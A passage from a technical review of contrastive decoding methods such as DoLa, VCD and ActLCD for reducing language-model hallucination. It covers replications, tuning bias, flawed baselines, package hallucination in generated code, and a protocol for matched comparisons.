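| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |

On LLaMA 7B, the published MC2 gain from 41% to 64% shrinks to 41% to 52%, so about half of it came from the scoring. On Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, essentially all of the apparent gain came from the scoring.

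Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax only on TruthfulQA. On FACTOR, LLaMA 7B improved from 58% to 63% in the replication, a slightly larger gain than the published one.

### Ten models from seven families

Da Silva and colleagues ran the corrected method on ten models from seven families, counting each generation of Llama as a family. They tried four sets of candidate layers at β = 0.1, kept the best set, and then tried six values of β from 0 to 0.9. The table shows the setting with the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA and the highest accuracy on FACTOR's news passages. Reporting the best setting favours DoLa, because the plain model has no settings to tune.

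| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
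| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA 7B improved on both benchmarks. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but lost 3 points on FACTOR. The later Llama models, Mistral and OLMo gained at most a point, and both Qwen models got worse on TruthfulQA.

Some of these numbers are uncertain because the appendix gives different ones. It lists a plain MC2 of 58% for Llama 3 70B, which would turn the tie into a 2-point loss. It also lists a plain MC2 of 49% for Qwen 2 7B, but this is probably a copying error, because all three of that model's plain scores there are identical to those of one of its DoLa runs.

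Most of the large loss on Qwen 2 72B is due to the threshold, β. The model's MC2 of 46% comes from β = 0.5, the setting with the highest MC1. At β = 0.1, MC2 was 60%, 3 points below the plain model.

The threshold is just as important for LLaMA 7B. The corrected gain appears at β = 0, with no constraint. At β = 0.1, MC2 was 44% and MC1 was slightly below the plain model's. A ready-made true answer may contain a word to which the model assigns a low probability. Chuang and colleagues gave every token that failed the constraint a score of −1000, so a single such token makes the whole answer's score very low. Their paper gives β = 0.1, but their scores with the softmax are within 0.2 points of the replication's scores at β = 0 on MC1, MC2 and MC3. The constraint may therefore have been inactive in their runs.

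Da Silva and colleagues also never tried the upper half of the layers at β = 0 on Llama 2 7B, although that combination worked on LLaMA 7B. They first compared sets of layers at β = 0.1, where the set of all layers beat the upper half by only five questions out of 817, and then varied β only for the winning set.

This could explain a conflicting result in *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compared DoLa with a new contrastive method. *HICD* reports that DoLa raised Llama 2 7B's MC1 from 28.5% to 34.5% and its MC2 from 43.3% to 55.9%. The scores without DoLa on these two measures almost match the replication's. The paper's DoLa scores on LLaMA 7B match the ones with the softmax, so the scoring flaw is an unlikely explanation. DoLa may therefore help Llama 2 7B. For Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, the choice of layers changed each TruthfulQA score by at most half a point, so a different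 search order would probably have made little difference.

### When true and false answers appear together

Da Silva and colleagues also measured the probabilities of true and false answers at every layer. In the models they plotted, both stayed low through the early layers and then began to rise at the same layer, whereas DoLa depends on the false answer becoming likely at an earlier layer than the true one.

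If "Seattle" and "Olympia" still have 45% and 40% at the last layer, but both have 0.1% at the picked layer, the ratios are 450 and 400. After the softmax, "Seattle" has 53% and "Olympia" 47%, the same proportions as at the last layer. More generally, a picked layer with no preference among the tokens leaves the last layer's distribution unchanged.

The replication's figures closely fit this case. At β = 0, MC2 was 48.17% with DoLa and 48.14% without it for Mistral, 39.52% and 39.57% for OLMo, and 48.84% both times for Llama 3 8B. At β = 0.1, letting DoLa choose from every layer gave exactly the same TruthfulQA scores on all three models as limiting it to the lower half, so it apparently always picked an early layer. Choosing the most distant layer may therefore favour layers that have not yet formed any prediction, when DoLa needs one with a plausible wrong answer.

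This account may not hold for every question, because average curves can hide questions on which the true answer rises later. The cause of the pattern is also unknown. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that it came from a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, but OLMo's checkpoints already showed it after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage.

### Applying the contrast only to some tokens

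*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DoLa's contrast but adds a small policy network, trained to switch it on or off for each token. GPT-4o first marked the false parts of generated answers. The policy then learned to apply the contrast at those tokens, with a penalty of 5 for missing one and 1 for applying the contrast needlessly.

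The tests compared ActLCD with greedy decoding on five newer models. The models wrote their own answers, so the scoring flaw in the multiple-choice tests does not apply. GPT-4o-mini judged the TruthfulQA answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Truthful: greedy | Truthful: DoLa | Truthful: ActLCD | GSM8K: greedy | GSM8K: DoLa | GSM8K: ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
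| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.3 | 59.2 | 68.9 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 71.8 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.1 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |

DoLa itself made answers more truthful on four of the five models, so its effect on written answers can't be inferred from the lack of improvement in the multiple-choice replication. As in 2023, much of the gain in the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness came from informativeness. With Llama 3.1, the share of informative answers rose from 66.6% to 87.2%. On LongFact, which asks for long factual answers, DoLa changed the share of true statements by less than 1 percentage point on every model.

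ActLCD beat greedy decoding in every row, but it used labels that greedy decoding and DoLa did not. The labelling prompts for TruthfulQA include the reference answers, and Zhang and colleagues don't state, when describing the labelling, whether they excluded the test questions from the policy's training data. If the training data included those questions, the gains could be inflated.

A simpler switch, which needs no labels, applies the contrast only when the model's confidence is above a fixed threshold. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, the switch did worse than greedy decoding on four of the five models at all three thresholds.

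The same tests show that DoLa can be slower than the original measurements suggest. It added 1% to 8% to the time per token on the first LLaMA models, but 33% on Llama 3.1 and more than 50% on GLM-4 and Gemma 2. A likely reason is that DoLa computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at every candidate layer, and vocabularies have grown from 32,000 tokens in the first LLaMA models to 256,000 in Gemma 2.

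### Contrasts with a deliberately damaged pass

Other recent methods deliberately weaken the model to create a pass for contrast. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) blocks attention to punctuation in layers 0 to 4 in one pass and attention to content words in layers 5 to 16 in another. It contrasts each pass with the original and averages the two results. On Llama 2 7B, it raised MC1 from 34.2% to 37.7% and MC2 from 60.4% to 66.7%. On Llama 3 8B, it raised MC1 from 34.7% to 40.1% and MC2 from 64.1% to 66.2%.

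The plain scores are suspiciously high, because a "greedy" baseline should match any other plain run on a multiple-choice test. The table compares LayerCake's baseline with the replication's plain scores under both scoring rules. Each cell gives MC1, MC2 and MC3.

| Plain model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, normal scoring | 28.5 / 43.4 / 20.8 | 32.0 / 48.8 / 23.9 |
| Replication, sham method | 33.5 / 61.8 / 30.6 | 34.3 / 64.9 / 32.8 |
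| LayerCake's greedy baseline | 34.2 / 60.4 / 32.6 | 34.7 / 64.1 / 33.3 |

LayerCake's baseline is much closer to the sham method, which suggests that LayerCake's scoring also rewards longer answers. Both sides of the comparison would then share this bias, but contrasting layers could still raise the score by strengthening it.

Tests with written answers are better evidence for LayerCake. It raised Llama 2 7B's exact matches from 41.1% to 51.1% on TriviaQA and from 18.2% to 21.6% on Natural Questions.

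Tuning is also a concern, because Wu and colleagues divided the layers into ranges after studying attention on all of TruthfulQA and then compared the ranges on the same benchmark. The choice of range has a large effect, since blocking content words in the last four layers lowered MC2 to 47.2%, far below the plain model.

In *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the weakened model by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B on hallucinated answers. They added small disturbances to the word embeddings to make the training examples harder, and contrasted the resulting model with the chat version. Compared with greedy decoding, their method, RCD, raised MC1 from 37.6% to 50.1% and MC2 from 54.6% to 74.4%. RCD includes the softmax that DoLa's scoring omits, so that omission doesn't explain these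 gains. RCD also raised exact matches on TriviaQA from 46.5% to 51.2%.

Accuracy on FACTOR rose by 0.4 points on the news passages (about four of 1,036) but by 12.7 points on the expert passages (30 of 236). Sheng and colleagues chose the training data and the size of the disturbance separately for each benchmark, and no single weakened model produced all the best results. Training on false summaries gave the 50.1% on MC1 but no gain on the expert passages. Training on false answers to questions gave the large gain on the expert passages but an MC1 of 43.1%, which is still 5.5 points above greedy decoding. The choice of training data therefore explains only part of the improvement on TruthfulQA. All the tests used Llama 2 models.

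HICD, a method from Jiang and colleagues, uses the labelled right and wrong answers in each dataset to choose which attention heads to damage, then makes those heads spread their attention evenly over the text. On Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, from 78.3% to 84.3%. On TruthfulQA, it raised MC2 from 43.3% to 51.3% but lowered MC1 from 28.5% to 24.0%.

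MC2 can rise without the ranking improving. If a true answer has 20% of the probability and a false one 80%, a method that flattens the split to 35% and 65% adds 15 points to MC2 on that question, but the false answer remains more probable. DoLa showed the same pattern in Sheng and colleagues' tests, where MC2 rose by 6.2 points and MC1 fell by 4.7.

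## One fixed setting across tasks, model families and sizes

The best training data for RCD's weakened model differed between benchmarks, so a user who doesn't know what kind of question will come next can't choose the right version. Testing a method with one fixed setting on all datasets shows how it performs for a user who never changes the setting, whereas tuning it separately for each dataset shows the most it can achieve there.

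Tuning also produces some gain by chance. Suppose five settings have the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the five scores will on average be 1.16 points above the true accuracy, and the best of nine will be 1.49 points above it. Greedy decoding has no setting to tune, so it doesn't get this gain. In practice the gain is smaller, because all settings are tested on the same questions, which makes their errors correlated.

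### Fourteen decoders on Llama 2

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 decoding methods on Llama 2, a family of open text models from 2023. The study ran the base model, trained only to continue text, on 14 tests of programming, mathematics, summarisation, translation, common sense and open-ended writing. It ran the chat version, which had further training to follow instructions (alignment), on 12. The models are old, but few studies have run so many methods on both a base and a chat model.

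Their contrastive decoding used a separate model with 1.1 billion parameters as the weakened pass, with β = 0.1 and five contrast strengths from 0.1 to 0.9. They tried nine temperatures for sampling and two sets of layers for DoLa.

To average over such different tests, they divided each score by the best score any method reached on that test and multiplied by 100. The table shows the averages for the 7B models, both with a setting tuned for each dataset and with the best single setting.

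| Method | Base, tuned | Base, fixed | Chat, tuned | Chat, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Beam search | 81.0 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 95.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 92.9 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 89.4 |
| DoLa | 89.9 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| Temperature sampling | 95.4 | 83.8 | 95.0 | 91.1 |
| Top-p sampling | 80.6 | 79.7 | 91.8 | 89.6 |

On the base model, fixing the setting lowered the score by 9.42 points for contrastive decoding and 11.59 for temperature sampling. On the chat model, the drops were about 3.4 and 3.9 points. The fixed-setting scores are still somewhat optimistic because Shi and colleagues chose each setting for its average score on these same tests, and it could work less well on an unfamiliar task.

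The losses are large because the best setting differs between tests. The best contrast strength on the base model was 0.1 for translation and summaries, 0.3 for programming and mathematics, and 0.9 for open-ended writing. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.3 to 0.7 after alignment. The best setting also depends on how the user combines the outputs. The chat model's best temperature on GSM8K was 0.5 with one answer per problem and 0.9 with a majority vote over 20 answers, since a vote benefits from variety.

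Contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding on average even with a fixed setting, but this is weak evidence about hallucination. With tuned settings, it led by 14.4 points on the base model, and about 12 of those points came from the three open-ended writing tests. Those tests measure how closely generated text resembles human text, and greedy decoding did badly because its output was repetitive. On the other 11 tests, contrastive decoding averaged 95.3 and greedy decoding averaged 92.7. Some of that difference may come from tuning. The 1.2-point lead on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, amounts to two problems.

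### Factual statements, and answers that don't end

FActScore, the test most closely related to hallucination, measures the share of supported statements in biographies of 500 people. It was run only on the chat model. Greedy decoding scored 44.74%, contrastive decoding 46.11% and DoLa 36.37%.

Contrastive decoding's gain of 1.4 points is smaller than that of beam search, which scored 47.80% without a weakened pass. Because the top three methods all work without random draws, Shi and colleagues conclude that such methods tend to hallucinate less. But greedy decoding, which also makes no random draws, came eleventh of 14, behind four of the six sampling methods. Every method ahead of it had a setting the researchers could choose, so part of their lead may again come from tuning.

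DoLa scored low because it often failed to end its answers properly, as Shi and colleagues found when they read its outputs on the chat model. This also mattered on XSUM, which asks for a one-sentence summary. DoLa's score there for overlap with the reference summary was 8.84, compared with 16.42 for greedy decoding. On general instructions, the judge preferred DoLa's answers to an older model's 55.4% of the time, compared with 76.4% for greedy decoding. But on HumanEval, DoLa had the best score of all 14 methods, at 15.85%.

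DoLa's preference for tokens that gain probability in the later layers could explain the failure to stop. If the earlier layer already predicts the end of the answer, the end token gets a low score, and any other token that passes the plausibility constraint can score higher. The model then writes another sentence, which may contain more false statements. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

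### How size and alignment change the spread

Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice of decoding method matters less in larger models. To measure how much it matters, they divided the standard deviation of the 14 methods' scores by the mean score. From 7B to 70B, this relative spread fell on all three tests they ran on base models: from 25.8% to 15.2% on MBPP (a programming test), from 23.1% to 11.9% on GSM8K, and from 28.8% to 16.0% on continuing news articles.

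For base models, that conclusion depends on dividing the spread by the mean. On GSM8K, the mean score rose fourfold between 7B and 70B, so the spread in percentage points grew even though the relative spread fell. The last column below is the relative spread multiplied by the mean.

| Llama 2 model | Greedy, GSM8K | Contrastive, GSM8K | Relative spread | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 13.9 | 17.2 | 23.1% | 3.3 |
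| 13B base | 28.8 | 33.4 | 18.7% | 5.1 |
| 70B base | 57.4 | 63.9 | 11.9% | 6.7 |
| 7B chat | 24.8 | 26.5 | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 13B chat | 34.6 | 36.6 | 4.1% | 1.5 |
| 70B chat | 51.9 | 52.2 | 2.3% | 1.2 |

Contrastive decoding's lead over greedy decoding also grew with model size on the base models, from 3.3 to 6.5 points. On the chat models, the lead never exceeded 2.1 points and fell to 0.3 at 70B.

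Alignment therefore reduced the spread far more clearly than size did. A likely reason is that aligned models are more confident. On GSM8K, the average entropy of the 7B model's predictions fell from 1.05 to 0.27 after alignment. Sampling then picks the most probable token more often, and the plausibility constraint more often leaves contrastive decoding only one token to choose from.

Shi and colleagues also tested seven other model families or variants, such as Qwen and Mistral, but left out contrastive decoding and DoLa. They explain that it is hard to find a suitable weak model for each family and to decide which layers DoLa should use. Anyone applying either method to a new model has the same problem.

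### The usual VCD and DoLa settings on four image models

For their comparison with AIR, Sun and colleagues kept the settings the same across four vision-language models, running VCD with its standard setting (α = 1, β = 0.1) and DoLa with one set of layers. Each cell gives the change in CHAIR-S compared with greedy decoding, first with a limit of 256 tokens and then with 64. Negative numbers mean fewer captions with a false object.

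| Model | VCD, 256 / 64 tokens | DoLa, 256 / 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +7.6 / +2.0 | +2.2 / +1.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | −3.0 / −0.8 | −1.0 / −0.2 |
| InstructBLIP | −4.6 / +4.3 | −1.9 / −1.7 |
| Shikra | −0.5 / +1.2 | +0.3 / −2.1 |

VCD reduced hallucination on three models at 256 tokens but on only one at 64. Many of these differences could be due to chance if the test used 500 images, a common number for CHAIR. VCD may also have been at a disadvantage, because its official configuration uses sampling. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that a setting that helps one model will help another.

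MiniGPT-4 was the only model on which VCD lowered CHAIR-S at both limits, but VCD also lowered its MM-Vet score for general skills from 20.0 to 14.2. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD made captions worse but raised the MM-Vet score from 27.6 to 28.3.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers increasingly let language models choose the packages, or ready-made pieces of software, that their code depends on. A model may recommend a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker then uploads malicious code under that name, anyone who follows the recommendation installs that code.

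Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether decoding methods reduce recommendations of packages that don't exist. They used eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and tested them on Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. For each language, GPT-4o-mini turned the descriptions of 1,000 popular packages into programming tasks, one per package. The models answered each of these 4,000 prompts with only a list of packages.

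The main measure is the package hallucination rate, the share of recommended names that don't exist. The researchers checked every name against the language's public registry as of March 2026 and against the list of modules that come with the language. Earlier studies had left out these built-in modules, so they counted valid recommendations such as Python's "math" as hallucinations. Including the modules can change which method looks better. In Python, greedy decoding had a lower rate than Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, when the modules were left out (27.4% against 28.4%), but a slightly higher rate when they were included (19.3% against 19.0%).

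Each method kept one setting across all models and languages. The sampling baseline used temperature 1 and top-k 50, which is close to direct sampling. Contrastive decoding used a contrast strength of 0.5. Nudging switched to another model whenever the main model's most probable token had a probability below 0.4. Retrieval added five packages from the registry to the prompt. ActLCD was modified to apply DoLa's contrast whenever the prediction's entropy was at least 1, instead of using the original method's trained policy.

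Djire and colleagues publish a rate for every combination of model, language and method. The table shows the average of these 32 rates for each method, and the average without the two DeepSeek models.

| Method | All eight models | Without the two DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% |
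| ActLCD with an entropy rule | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Self-Refine | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 17.3% |

### How two models decide DoLa's average

Over all eight models, DoLa was the worst method, 8.3 points worse than sampling. Without the two DeepSeek models, it was 6.2 points better than sampling but still 1.4 points worse than greedy decoding. The DeepSeek models had average rates of 88% and 77% with DoLa, so including or excluding them determined whether the method looked harmful or mildly useful.

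Results on the remaining models also differ by family. DoLa beat greedy decoding in all four languages on Mistral 7B, with an average hallucination rate of 13.3% against 17.6%, and lost in all four on both Gemma models. The baseline matters here too. Djire and colleagues emphasise that contrastive decoding reduced hallucination in 19 of 32 cases, but that comparison is with sampling, and it beat greedy decoding in only 14.

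They describe DoLa's success as dependent on the model's architecture, but their choice of candidate layers is at least as plausible a cause of the differences between models. They used layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 as candidates in every model, although layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model and two thirds of the way through a 24-layer one, so the same layer numbers don't give every model an equivalent weakened pass.

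Zhang and colleagues had already tested DoLa on package recommendations when they introduced ActLCD. They chose between the lower and upper layers for each model, because the better choice differed between models even on the same task. With this choice, DoLa had a lower hallucination rate than greedy decoding on two newer DeepSeek models, in both Python and JavaScript. For DeepSeek-V2, the rate fell from 18.5% to 16.2% in Python and from 17.4% to 12.4% in JavaScript. These are different models from the ones that failed, but the result is evidence against a general incompatibility between DoLa and DeepSeek.

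But choosing layers for each model did not make DoLa reliable. Across nine models and two languages, it beat greedy decoding in 8 of 18 cases. On CodeGemma, it raised the JavaScript hallucination rate from 12.9% to 22.4%. ActLCD with its trained policy beat greedy decoding in 17 of the 18 cases, so the entropy rule's poor result in the later study is weak evidence about the original method.

Methods other than DoLa also failed on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Sampling had an average rate of 23%, while contrastive decoding had 47%, the entropy rule 48% and nudging 51%. These methods choose tokens in different ways, so the cause could be a shared software problem, such as a wrongly formatted prompt. That would also explain the size of the failure better than an unsuitable layer would.

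### Unmatched settings and suspicious columns

DoLa and the entropy rule ran with a repetition penalty of 1.2, but the settings listed for the other methods include no repetition penalty. This penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Package names often share parts, as "serde" and "serde_json" do in Rust, so the penalty can push a model away from a real name and towards an invented one. It could also help by stopping a model from producing a long list of variations. Only a run of greedy decoding with the same penalty would separate the penalty's effect from that of the contrast.

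The sampling and greedy rates are identical to the last digit in all four languages, both for Llama 3.1 8B and for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. This can hardly be a coincidence, because sampling at temperature 1 should produce different lists from greedy decoding. The paper reports the sampling rates elsewhere with a spread over three runs, so the greedy rates are probably the wrong ones. Leaving out Llama as well as DeepSeek gives averages of 29.1% for sampling, 20.0% for greedy decoding and 22.1% for DoLa, which increases greedy decoding's lead over DoLa from 1.4 to 2.1 points.

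Judging by the published package counts, the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models also received about 500 prompts per language in each run, rather than the 1,000 given in the description. The smaller number makes these models' rates less precise but doesn't necessarily favour any method.

Despite these problems, results from the two families with usable greedy scores at two sizes support the idea that decoding matters less in larger models. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered the average rate by 23.6 points on Qwen 1.5B but by 7.6 on Qwen 3B. On Gemma, the reduction was 14.4 points at 1B and 1.6 at 4B. The larger models also hallucinated less under sampling, so a better decoder had less to correct.

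### Retrieval and the JavaScript failure

Retrieval had the lowest average rate and was the best method in 19 of the 32 cases. Across Python, Ruby and Rust, it lowered the average from 31.8% under sampling to 12.1%. In these three languages, it raised the rate only for Mistral in Rust.

In JavaScript, retrieval raised the hallucination rate on seven of the eight models, and the rate rose by an average of 12.7 points across all eight. Gemma 1B went from 33.7% to 60.9%. Since the retrieved packages should all come from the registry, copying them correctly would lower the rate. Djire and colleagues suspect the JavaScript index or the retrieval settings. A mismatch between how the index writes a name and how the checking program reads it would also raise the rate, by counting real packages as hallucinations.

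Whatever the cause, the same retrieval setting worked in three languages and failed in the fourth. A fixed setting can therefore be unreliable for retrieval methods as well as for methods that change token scores.

### Whether the remaining recommendations are useful

A model can lower its hallucination rate by recommending fewer packages. In Python, nudging produced 78% fewer recommendations than sampling, contrastive decoding 69% fewer and greedy decoding 40% fewer. A programmer may want a short list of safe names, but a model could also avoid hallucinations by recommending nothing.

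Djire and colleagues therefore introduced a package utility score. For each task, they built a reference set of k packages: the one that the task was based on and those with the most similar descriptions. They then combined two shares in the same way as F1:

- precision, the share of recommended packages that are in the reference set
- recall, the share of the reference set that the model recommended

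Suppose a model recommends four packages, and one of them is in a reference set of five. Precision is 25%, recall is 20%, and the utility score is 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.45, or about 22%.

As k rose from 1 to 10, average precision changed only from 13.1% to 14.8%, but recall fell from 23.4% to 2.7%. Much of this fall comes from how recall is calculated, because a model that recommends one package can't exceed 10% recall when the reference set has ten. The average utility score was 15.5 at k = 1 and 4.3 at k = 10, but 21.0 when the reference set was made of the packages that appeared in code written for the same task.

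Greedy decoding had the highest average utility with every reference set, followed by Self-Refine and then nudging. It also had a lower hallucination rate than sampling. On the DeepSeek models, the methods that alter token choice had utility scores near zero, so their outputs were neither real nor relevant. The comparison apparently leaves out retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the real packages that retrieval added were also the right ones.

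When the models wrote complete programs instead of lists, sampling and greedy decoding produced almost no syntax errors on six of the eight models. The methods that alter token choice introduced some, mostly in Rust and JavaScript. With nudging, 29% of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's Rust programs had a syntax error.

### Prompts that contain a false package name

The ranking changes again when the user asks for a package that doesn't exist. Djire and colleagues wrote 4,000 prompts that instruct the model to install and use an invented package. Averaged over the 32 combinations of model and language, the hallucination rate was 73% with sampling, 75% with greedy decoding and 85% with DoLa. Retrieval and Self-Refine lowered it to 59% and 60%.

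Greedy decoding lost its advantage because the false name is now often the most probable continuation. DoLa did worse than greedy decoding in 24 of the 32 cases, and it cannot look up whether a name exists.

Self-Refine requires a model to recognise a false name before removing it, and its effect depended heavily on the model. It lowered the average rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 73% to 43%, but raised it slightly on Gemma 1B and both DeepSeek models.

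### How far the evidence reaches

All these results come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The largest, Qwen 2 72B, did not benefit from DoLa in the ten-model replication. Most tests of the contrastive methods for images used models of up to 13B parameters, and even at those sizes ICD helped some models and harmed others.

Current frontier models are aligned and much more capable than any of these models. The small differences in scores between decoding methods on Llama 2's chat models suggest that the choice of method would matter little on frontier models, but this is an extrapolation from old models and from tests that mostly don't measure hallucination.

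For models that run on a provider's servers, the first obstacle is access to token scores. VCD and ICD need scores for the same candidate tokens from an original pass and a weakened one. Log-probabilities are sufficient, because within one pass they differ from the logits only by a constant, which cancels in the softmax. But a list of only the most probable tokens may not be enough, because a token can pass the plausibility constraint in the original pass and be missing from the list for the weakened one. The user would also have to request one token at a time from both passes, because each new token depends on the combined scores.

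DoLa needs predictions from earlier layers, and SID and AvisC change how the model processes image tokens internally. None of the three can be used through an interface that returns only text and final token probabilities, although the provider could run them on its own servers.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered only temperature and top-p as decoding controls. Providers change their interfaces often, so this may not hold for current models, and anyone planning to use a contrastive method would need to check the documentation for the specific model. If the model allows a low temperature, a user can at least approximate greedy decoding, which beat both DoLa and contrastive decoding on average in the package tests.

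## How to set up a matched comparison

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can test a contrastive method without relying on published baselines. A full test takes eight runs of one model on the same images or questions.

| Run | Constraint | Contrast | How the model picks a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | no effect | no | always the top token |
| Greedy decoding with contrast | yes | yes | always the top token |
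| Direct sampling | no | no | at random, temperature 1 |
| Constraint only | yes | no | at random, temperature 1 |
| Contrast only | no | yes | at random, temperature 1 |
| Contrast with constraint | yes | yes | at random, temperature 1 |
| Temperature-matched sampling | yes | no | at random, temperature matched to the previous run |
| Sham control | yes | a sham in its place | same rule as the run it is compared with |

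The useful information is in the differences between runs.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling and greedy decoding | the effect of random draws |
| Constraint only and direct sampling | the effect of the constraint on the plain model |
| Contrast only and direct sampling | the effect of the contrast, including sharpening |
| Contrast with constraint and constraint only | what the contrast adds to the constraint |
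| Contrast with constraint and temperature-matched sampling | what the contrast adds beyond sharpening |
| Contrast with constraint and the sham | whether it matters which token or question gets which adjustment |
| Greedy decoding with and without contrast | whether the contrast improves the choice of the top token |

Four of the runs cover every combination of constraint and contrast under sampling, and all four are necessary because the two can interact. Suppose accuracy is 80% with direct sampling, 82% with only the constraint, 79% with only the contrast, and 84% with both. The constraint raises accuracy by 2 points without the contrast and by 5 points with it. The contrast lowers accuracy by 1 point without the constraint but raises it by 2 points with it. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the 4-point gain comes from the constraint.

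### Matching the temperature and building the sham

To match the temperature, researchers can feed the same finished captions through the plain model and the contrastive method, and average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions. Using the same captions matters because entropy depends on the preceding text. Raising the plain model's temperature always raises its entropy, unless all the remaining tokens are equally likely, so a simple search finds the temperature at which the two averages match. Entropy at individual positions may still differ, since the contrastive method may sharpen some predictions more than others.

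For a yes-or-no test, the sham adds the same constant to the margin of "yes" over "no" on every question. Researchers should choose the constant that makes the sham answer "yes" as often as the contrastive method. If the contrastive method is then 1 point more accurate than the sham on a balanced test, its true-positive rate must be 1 point higher and its false-positive rate 1 point lower. Under greedy decoding, this means that it discriminates better.

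For captions, the sham replaces the contrast with random noise of equal size, drawn separately for each token. Bendre and colleagues estimated the size of VCD's adjustments from about 1.68 million values among the top ten candidates. Measuring only the tokens that pass the constraint would be more exact, because the other tokens can't affect the output.

### What to hold equal

Besides the model and the images, all eight runs should share the following:

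- the prompt and the conversation template, word for word
- the token limit, since CHAIR-S more than doubles between 64 and 256 tokens
- the repetition penalty, which Djire and colleagues listed only for DoLa and ActLCD
- any top-p or top-k filter, including one that the software applies by default
- the numerical precision, the software and the type of graphics card
- the script that reads the answers or finds the objects

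Numerical precision has little effect on short answers. Bendre and colleagues computed the plain model's greedy accuracy on the same 9,000 POPE questions three times and got 85.49% once and 85.47% twice. Precision matters more in captions, where a rounding difference can decide a near-tie between two tokens. The same researchers switched Qwen2.5-VL to a different implementation of attention only where SID required it, so their SID captions may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the contrast. Chen and colleagues used several types of graphics card, but only one within each group of experiments.

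When the temperature is not 1, the constraint depends on whether it is computed before or after the temperature is applied. Bendre and colleagues compute it from the original probabilities and then apply the temperature. Applying the temperature T first changes the cutoff at β = 0.1 from 2.30 logits below the top token to 2.30 × T. In the kitchen example, with logits from 4 for "chair" down to 0 for "skateboard", computing the constraint first keeps "chair", "bowl" and "table" at any temperature. Applying the temperature first keeps only "chair" and "bowl" at T = 0.5, but all five words at T = 2. Two papers can therefore report the same β and temperature but use different constraints.

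A safe order is to apply the contrast, then the constraint based on the original probabilities, then the temperature, and finally any top-p or top-k filter. Chen and colleagues used this order for their AMBER descriptions.

### Tuning on separate images

Researchers should set aside some images for tuning, use them to choose every setting, and then keep those settings fixed for all test sets and models. The split must be by image, because the tuning and test sets are not independent if both contain questions about the same photograph.

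Each method should also be tuned over the same number of settings. If one method is tuned over five contrast strengths and four values of β, it gets 20 combinations, so the plain model should get 20 combinations of temperature and top-p. Testing on separate images removes the gain from picking a score that was high by chance, but a wider search can still find better settings.

Frozen settings have to mean the same thing in every model. For DoLa, researchers should therefore specify the candidate layers as fractions of the model's depth, not as layer numbers. They can also tune the settings for each model separately if they report those scores alongside the scores from the frozen settings.

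### How many captions are enough

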